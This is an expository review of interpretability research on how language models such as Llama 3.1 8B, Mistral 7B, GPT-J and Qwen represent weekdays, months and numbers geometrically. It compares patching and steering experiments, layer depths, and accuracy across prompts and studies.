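In Llama, the seven minima in the overall norm are shallow, with sensitivity only 12% higher between the days. The contrast is much stronger along the curve, but the response is still a soft step. If the sensitivity rises and falls like a wave whose highest value is 3.71 times its lowest, the middle half of the path from Monday to Tuesday accounts for 68% of the total movement in the later hidden state, compared with 50% for an even response. If the model rounded every point to the nearest day, almost all of the movement would occur in a narrow band around the midpoint.

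The seven peaks remained when Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 weekday tokens (each day with and without a leading space) from the output and measured the change in the remaining probabilities, although the overall signal shrank considerably. They ran this test because the existence of seven separate words for the days might explain the pattern, and because the logits of the day names changed substantially around the circle in the sentences about missed trains, even though those words had very little probability. The pattern also appeared in random sets of tokens and was strongest in tokens unrelated to weekdays, whose output directions were no closer to the day names than those of random tokens.

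### Time of day

Stepwise answers don't prove that the space between days is meaningless, because a model could respond in steps to a continuous quantity, as a thermostat does to temperature. Gupta and colleagues therefore looked for information that Llama might store between the days.

They began with time of day, using sentences of the form "It was 3 p.m. on Monday" with 22 different hours. Llama represented the hour mainly along a direction separate from the weekday circle, and 99.8% of the variation between the average states for different hours lay outside the circle's plane.

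The small remainder confirms what Engels and colleagues saw in Mistral. Early hours shifted a day's point towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but the largest shift was only 6.30 degrees. At 2.1 degrees per hour, that is about three hours, although the times of day covered nearly the full 24. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The time shifts had a consistent direction, which suggests that they aren't pure noise, but they are far too small for a continuous clock.

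Gupta and colleagues then tested whether these positions affect what the model predicts about time. They used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated an average predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time. They chose 12 sentence openings for which the model didn't already strongly favour one hour, and used each with all seven days.

The edit moved the hidden state on "Wednesday" up to halfway towards Tuesday or Thursday. On a continuous weekly clock, moving halfway would shift the time by 12 hours, but the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about one minute.

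To check whether edits of this size on the weekday token can affect the predicted hour at all, Gupta and colleagues took the average difference between the hidden states for "late" and "early" phrases, removed the part along the curve, and scaled the rest to the same length as the first edit. Moving the hidden state towards "early" made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier, and moving it towards "late" made it 1.1 hours later. A random direction of the same length changed it by less than 0.03 hours. The model can therefore get the time of day from the weekday token, but not from the position between two days.

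### Uncertainty between two days

A point between Monday and Tuesday might instead mean that the model isn't sure which day is right. The gradual shift in probability that Wurgaft and colleagues observed would fit this idea. Gupta and colleagues tested it with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". The wording varied in five steps, from "always" on one day and "never" on the other to the reverse. They read the layer 28 hidden state at the final full stop.

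Gupta and colleagues found that when a sentence was split evenly between Monday and Wednesday, Llama's hidden states formed two groups, one in Monday's direction and one in Wednesday's. The states were 21 to 27% shorter than in sentences that committed fully to one day. If Llama represented uncertainty by moving along an ideal circle, the states would have landed on Tuesday at full radius. If it averaged the two days' points, they would have landed in Tuesday's direction with a radius 38% smaller. For days two apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the fitted circle's radius, while the average distance from the nearest day's angle stayed at about a fifth of a day.

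When a sentence favoured the other day, 76 to 95% of the hidden states lay in that day's direction, and they lay further from the centre when the sentence favoured it more strongly. The radius therefore varies with the stated confidence, but the angle mostly stays near one of the two days.

This result is least clear for neighbouring days, which matter most here. An angle halfway between Monday and Wednesday already represents Tuesday, so a model could hardly use it to represent uncertainty between the other two. No weekday lies between Monday and Tuesday, so an angle between them has no such conflict. But when Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with five other wordings, including percentages and odds, the groups for neighbouring days were too close to separate cleanly. The case against a continuous scale of uncertainty is therefore stronger for days two or three apart than for neighbouring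 days.

### Weekdays in web text

Artificial sentences may miss anything that belongs between two weekdays, so Gupta and colleagues also collected 49,678 excerpts from web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane containing the circle and projected the rest onto it.

These hidden states don't appear to form seven tight groups. States for the same day typically lay 0.65 times the circle's radius from their average, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. Many points must therefore lie between days.

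To find out why, Gupta and colleagues replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and ran all seven versions. The preceding text mostly shifted the seven points together, without turning them around the circle. After they subtracted the average of the seven versions from each version, the typical scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 radii and seven separate groups appeared.

If one article shifts every weekday's point halfway towards the next day's usual position, Monday is no more like Tuesday than before, because Tuesday's point has moved by the same amount. A day's position therefore has to be judged relative to where the other days would be in the same text.

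This explanation depends on subtracting a shared shift that later layers don't receive directly. The model processes one version of the excerpt, not seven, so it would have to infer the shift from other parts of the hidden state. Gupta and colleagues show that the groups separate after the subtraction, but they don't show that the model makes a similar correction.

All the excerpts also end with the name of a single day, so the hidden state on "Monday" is likely to stay close to Monday even if the model can represent points between days elsewhere. Text about an event that runs overnight from Monday to Tuesday would be a harder test, especially if the hidden state were read at a later word. But Gupta and colleagues found that the circle shrank to roughly a tenth of its size at tokens after the weekday, which would make that reading difficult.

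### Weighing the two readings

Together, the tests favour seven states over a continuous ring for the starting day in Llama 3.1 8B. The hour experiment is the strongest evidence because it edits the model and includes a direction that does change the prediction. The sensitivity map is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekday logits contribute substantially to the pattern, and that nobody yet knows what causes the flat areas or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural hidden states. Heimersheim also co-wrote much of the earlier work supporting that link, so independent tests would be useful.

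The curve may account for some of the sensitivity between days. Gupta and colleagues measured the seven averages it passes through, and the spline fills in the rest. Seven averages can differ in up to six dimensions, not just the two in which they form a circle. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday therefore blends any other features that distinguish the two words, and the model may react to this unusual blend instead of to the angle. Another path between the same days might be less sensitive. Gupta and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that it is also a reason not to assume that points on a fitted curve have a meaning.

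Wurgaft and colleagues' findings still hold for the answer at layer 28. Probabilities can vary continuously even when the possible answers are seven separate words, so a halfway point at that layer can split the probability evenly between Monday and Tuesday without representing a time between them. The team's curve is useful for controlling the output, but the smooth changes in probability don't show that Llama represents weekdays on a continuous scale.

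Edits that move a point by whole days don't depend on whether answers change smoothly or in steps between days, because they never place the point between two days. Stepwise answers also don't rule out addition by angles, since later layers could add two angles and then move the result towards the nearest day.

Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays, which have seven distinct values, so their results may not extend to other circles or curves. They suggest colour as a better test because it varies continuously. Numbers would also be a useful test, because the helix fitted in GPT-J has a point for 37.5 as well as for 37 and 38. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted and patched only whole numbers. Inserting 37.5 at an early layer and comparing the logits of the two neighbouring sums would show whether GPT-J also responds in steps.

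## Differences between Mistral, Llama and GPT-J

GPT-J seems to add numbers with the Clock algorithm, Llama 3.1 8B adds months in base ten, and Mistral 7B computes a weekday from its angle on a circle. These results don't establish that the models use different methods, because many apparent differences between models are also differences between tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J on sums, while Engels and colleagues tested Mistral on calendar questions. *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) made a more direct comparison by running the same month, weekday and clock questions on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen 2.5 7B.

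### Which edits exist for which model

The table lists edits that change a date or number in the hidden state while the model answers a calendar question or a sum. Haim and McNamee's "average shift" adds the difference between two months' average hidden states. A dash means that no study named in the table tried such an edit.

| Model | Calendar, input token | Calendar, last token | Sum, number token | Sum, last token |
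|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | – | – | Helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | Helix for $a+b$ (Kantamneni and Tegmark) |
| Pythia 6.9B | – | – | Helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | Helix for $a+b$ (Kantamneni and Tegmark) |
| Mistral 7B | Circle edit, fades at layers 15–17 (Engels and colleagues); average shift, first two thirds (Haim and McNamee) | Average shift, final third (Haim and McNamee) | – | – |
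| Llama 3 8B | Circle edit, fades at layers 15–17 (Engels and colleagues) | – | Digit flip, layer 3 (Levy and Geva) | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Average shift, first two thirds (Haim and McNamee); move along a curve, fades after layer 14 (Gupta and colleagues) | Phase edit, layer 18 (Feucht and colleagues); move along a curve, layer 28 (Wurgaft and colleagues); average shift, final third (Haim and McNamee) | Helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | Helix for $a+b$ (Kantamneni and Tegmark); phase edit, layer 18 (Feucht and colleagues) |
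| Qwen 2.5 7B | Average shift, first two thirds (Haim and McNamee) | Average shift, final third (Haim and McNamee) | – | – |

These studies made helix edits in GPT-J and calendar edits in Mistral, but did not make both kinds in either model. Helix edits are impractical in Mistral because it has one token per digit, so a multi-digit number has no single token to fit a helix to, and the model would produce the answer 62 one digit at a time. Kantamneni and Tegmark used only sums in which every number is a single token, and they point out that a model like Gemma-2-9B, which also has one token per digit, needs extra steps to put the digits together. A helix test in Mistral could use the hidden state on the last digit, where Levy and Geva could also read the earlier digits, but it would have to score the answer digit by digit.

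Digit tokens don't prevent a calendar edit in GPT-J, but researchers would first have to show that GPT-J can answer the questions. GPT-2 has circles for both days and months but does no better than guessing on the questions, so moving a day along its circle couldn't reliably produce the right new answer.

### Similar depths

Layer numbers aren't directly comparable across the models, because GPT-J has 28 layers and Mistral and Llama each have 32. The next table gives each stage's depth as a percentage of the model's layers.

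| Stage | GPT-J, sums | Mistral 7B, weekdays | Llama 3.1 8B, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention copies the inputs to the last token | Mostly 9–14 (32–50%) | 15–17 (47–53%) | About 15–18 (47–56%) |
| MLPs combine the inputs | 14–18 (50–64%) | Not located | 18 (56%) |
| The answer takes shape | 19–27 (68–96%): MLPs write to the logits | 17–29 (53–91%): circle of answers grows | 22–25 (69–78%): circle of answers appears |

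GPT-J, when adding numbers, and Llama, when adding months, both combine their inputs just past the halfway point of their layers. The clearest contrast is in the last row, where the circle of answers starts to grow at layer 17 in Mistral but doesn't reliably appear in Llama until layer 22 or later. Even this difference may come from the methods, because only Engels and colleagues subtracted the traces of the starting day and the duration before looking for the circle.

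### The same questions in three models

Haim and McNamee took their month and weekday prompts from Engels and colleagues, almost word for word, and added a 12-hour clock, with questions such as how many o'clock it is five hours from three o'clock. To change one month into another at layer $L$, they average the hidden states on each month's token over all prompts and subtract:

$$V_L(\alpha,\alpha') = \text{average of } h_L \text{ for } \alpha' - \text{average of } h_L \text{ for } \alpha.$$

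Here $\alpha$ is the original month and $\alpha'$ is the new one. Adding $V_L$ to the hidden state keeps whatever is specific to the prompt, but it changes every feature that distinguishes the two months, whether or not that feature is part of the circle. The edit therefore doesn't test the circle by itself.

They made the same kind of edit to the duration, for example from "Four" to "Seven", and to the last token. For the last token, they grouped the prompts by the answer the model gave, right or wrong. Mistral answers 59% of the weekday questions correctly, so grouping by the correct answer would have put about two in five hidden states in the wrong group.

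Their score is the change in the model's preference for the new answer $\gamma'$ over the old answer $\gamma$:

$$C = \left[\mathrm{logit}_{\text{after}}(\gamma') - \mathrm{logit}_{\text{after}}(\gamma)\right] - \left[\mathrm{logit}_{\text{before}}(\gamma') - \mathrm{logit}_{\text{before}}(\gamma)\right].$$

Changing January to February in "Four months from January is" should change the answer from May to June. If May leads by 5 logits before the edit and June leads by 2 afterwards, $C$ is 7. With the same starting lead, a $C$ of 4 would leave May ahead by one logit. Haim and McNamee report no hit rates that would show how often this happens.

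In all three models and on all three tasks, edits to the month or the duration had the larger effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and edits to the last token had the larger effect in the final third. The duration edit is a useful control because an edit to "Four" can't work simply by making the name of one month more likely. Haim and McNamee define the changeover as the layer where the curves for the duration edit and the last-token edit are closest. With a second, smoothed criterion, the position of the changeover differed between tasks by at most 2.5% of the model's depth, which is less than one layer in a 32-layer model.

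Gupta and colleagues report the missing success rates for Llama 3.1 8B. When they move a point along their curve by whole days, their formula reduces to adding the difference between two averages, as in Haim and McNamee's edit. This edit succeeded about 70% of the time on the weekday token in early layers and up to 83% on the last token in late layers. Feucht and colleagues measured 92% accuracy with the same question wording and no edit, so the early-layer edit loses roughly a quarter of the answers that Llama normally gets right.

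The two phases are real, but we'd expect them in any model that copies the month to the last token and forms the answer there. The agreement between Llama, Mistral and Qwen therefore doesn't show that they add in the same way.

In Llama, base-ten addition may delay the start of the late phase. Of the twelve questions with the answer July, six have a sum of 7 and six have a sum of 19. These sums are 144 degrees apart on the period-5 circle, so their average is 31% as far from the centre as either one. Averaging by month would therefore blur the sum that Llama represents just after layer 18. Grouping the prompts by sum instead should make last-token edits work a few layers earlier. Running both versions in Mistral would help show whether it also adds first and then converts the sum to a month.

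### Changing only the direction

Haim and McNamee also separated the direction of a hidden state from its length. For the direction-only edit, they scale every hidden state to length 1 and average the results for the target month. If $m$ is that average, the edited state points along $m$ and keeps its original length:

$$h' = \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{m}{\lVert m\rVert}.$$

For the length-only edit, they keep the direction and rescale the state to the average length for the target month.

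The length-only edit had no effect beyond noise at any token or layer. The direction-only edit worked well at the last token in the final third of the layers. It did almost nothing at the month and duration tokens, apart from small effects in the early layers of one model.

The late result has a plausible explanation. If $W$ is the matrix that turns the final hidden state into logits, then

$$Wh = \lVert h\rVert\,W\hat h,$$

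where $\hat h$ is $h$ scaled to length 1. A longer vector multiplies every logit by the same factor. It can increase May's lead over June, but it can't put June first. Llama, Mistral and Qwen also rescale the hidden state just before this step, which removes the influence of its length there altogether.

Haim and McNamee found a similar result in ordinary text when they compared hidden states on different words near the end of passages from Wikipedia, using sets of 1,000 passages. In late layers, states at a smaller angle to each other tended to give more similar predictions, but straight-line distance predicted this similarity poorly.

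The direction-only edit's failure in early layers is compatible with the success of the circle edits there in Mistral and Llama 3, because the two kinds of edit change different angles. A circle edit sets a point within the calendar plane, while the direction-only edit replaces the direction of the entire hidden state. Suppose the hidden states for all months share a component of length 10, and the months lie on a circle of radius 1 at right angles to it (both lengths are invented). Going from January to July is a 180-degree turn on the circle, but it turns the whole vector by only 11.4 degrees. The direction-only edit's failure in early layers is therefore not a failure to read the month from the circle.

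The failure is still puzzling. In the example, January's and July's vectors have the same length, so giving January's vector the direction of July's would produce July's vector. Full-layer patches on the month token work in early layers, and inserting the target month's average direction should come close to such a patch. The edit would be more likely to fail if it inserted the direction of the difference between the two months' averages, because that would discard everything the months have in common. However, Haim and McNamee's description suggests they used the target month's average. Their argument about logits applies only to the last token.

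They conclude that the geometry they studied becomes useful for steering predictions only in later layers. The edits to early layers by Engels and colleagues are direct evidence against this conclusion for position on the calendar circle.

### Helices in Pythia and Llama

Kantamneni and Tegmark compared three models on the same 10,000 sums. GPT-J solved 80.5%, Pythia 6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. All three did worse when the numbers were larger. The prompts differed slightly because "a+b=" alone had given much worse results, so they looked for a better prompt for each model. GPT-J and Pythia got the instruction "Output ONLY a number", while Llama's prompt introduced each sum as a correct addition problem. Llama seems to work well without the added text, since Feucht and colleagues measured 97% accuracy with the bare sum for numbers from 1 to 100.

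Results on the number token look similar in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama. In all three, patching in the helix or its circles worked better than patching in the principal components or the polynomial at most of the sizes tested, which ranged from one period to four.

The models differ at the last token, where the helix for $a+b$ has a weaker effect in Llama than in Mistral or GPT-J. This surprised Kantamneni and Tegmark because the helix for $a$ works so well in Llama. They suspect that Llama also uses other methods of addition, possibly because of its gated MLPs.

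An MLP neuron in GPT-J or Pythia passes one weighted sum of the hidden state through a nonlinear function. A gated neuron, like the 28 in Llama's layer 18, multiplies that result by a second weighted sum.

Gated MLPs should make a Clock easier to build, though they may make other methods easier too. A gated neuron can directly approximate the products of cosines that a Clock needs, whereas an ungated neuron has to get them from the curvature of its activation function.

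Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test their suggestion, but they mention that *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* found neurons in Llama 3 8B with activation patterns unlike those in GPT-J. The neurons that Feucht and colleagues later found in Llama 3.1 8B provide mixed evidence. Many of them read the two inputs through separate weighted sums on clock questions, but none does so on plain addition problems, where the helix for $a+b$ fits poorly. Feucht and colleagues also did not include a model with simple MLPs for comparison.

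Other differences could explain the weaker fit equally well:

- The helix leaves out periods 20 and 50, which Feucht and colleagues found in Llama's sums. Refitting it with these two added would be an easy test.
- Kantamneni and Tegmark patched only sums that the model solves. This leaves out about a fifth of the sums for GPT-J, mostly those with larger numbers, but hardly any for Llama. If the helix fits large sums less well, Llama's average would suffer more.
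- GPT-J and Pythia learned from the same collection of text, the Pile, while Llama's training data were different and far larger. Differences in the MLPs and in the training data therefore coincide in this comparison.

Mistral and Qwen also have gated MLPs, so a helix test adapted to their digit tokens would show whether the weaker fit is common to gated models or specific to Llama.

### Prompts and versions

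Accuracy without any edit varies even on the same questions, as the next table shows for durations of up to one week or one year.

| Study | Model | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 99% |
| Haim and McNamee | Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 95% |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 82% |
| Engels and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Haim and McNamee | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 59% | 85% |
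| Haim and McNamee | Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 70% |

Accuracy rises on weekdays and falls on months down the three Llama rows. The increase from 59% to 86% on weekdays (29 to 42 correct answers out of 49) probably comes mostly from the newer version of Llama. Haim and McNamee's weekday prompt differs from the original by one letter ("days of the week math" instead of "day of the week math"), both studies count the highest-scoring of the seven days as the answer, and Mistral's results hardly differ between the two studies.

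The other step is within Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues replaced the unfinished statement ("Four months from January is") with a question ("What month is four months after January?"). The model answered three more weekday questions correctly than in Haim and McNamee's test, but about 19 fewer month questions. Part of the drop in month questions may come from the scoring, since Haim and McNamee compared only the logits of the twelve months.

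The drop on months makes the errors after December even weaker evidence for base-ten addition. With the question format, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 67% of the 78 questions that pass December. With the unfinished statement, it made only about seven mistakes on all 144 questions, so its accuracy on those 78 must have been at least 91%. Most of the difficulty with passing December therefore depends on the prompt format. The swaps between sums and calendar questions are evidence that doesn't depend on these error rates, but Feucht and colleagues made them with the question format too, and nobody has repeated them with the unfinished statement.

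Model rankings also change with the task. Qwen beats Mistral by 18 percentage points on weekdays but loses to it by 15 on months, so testing on only one of these tasks could put either model ahead.

How good a hit rate is depends on the model and the prompt. An edit that produced the correct new weekday 55% of the time would be close to the 59% limit for Llama 3 8B with the original prompt, but far below the 92% that Llama 3.1 8B reaches with the question format.
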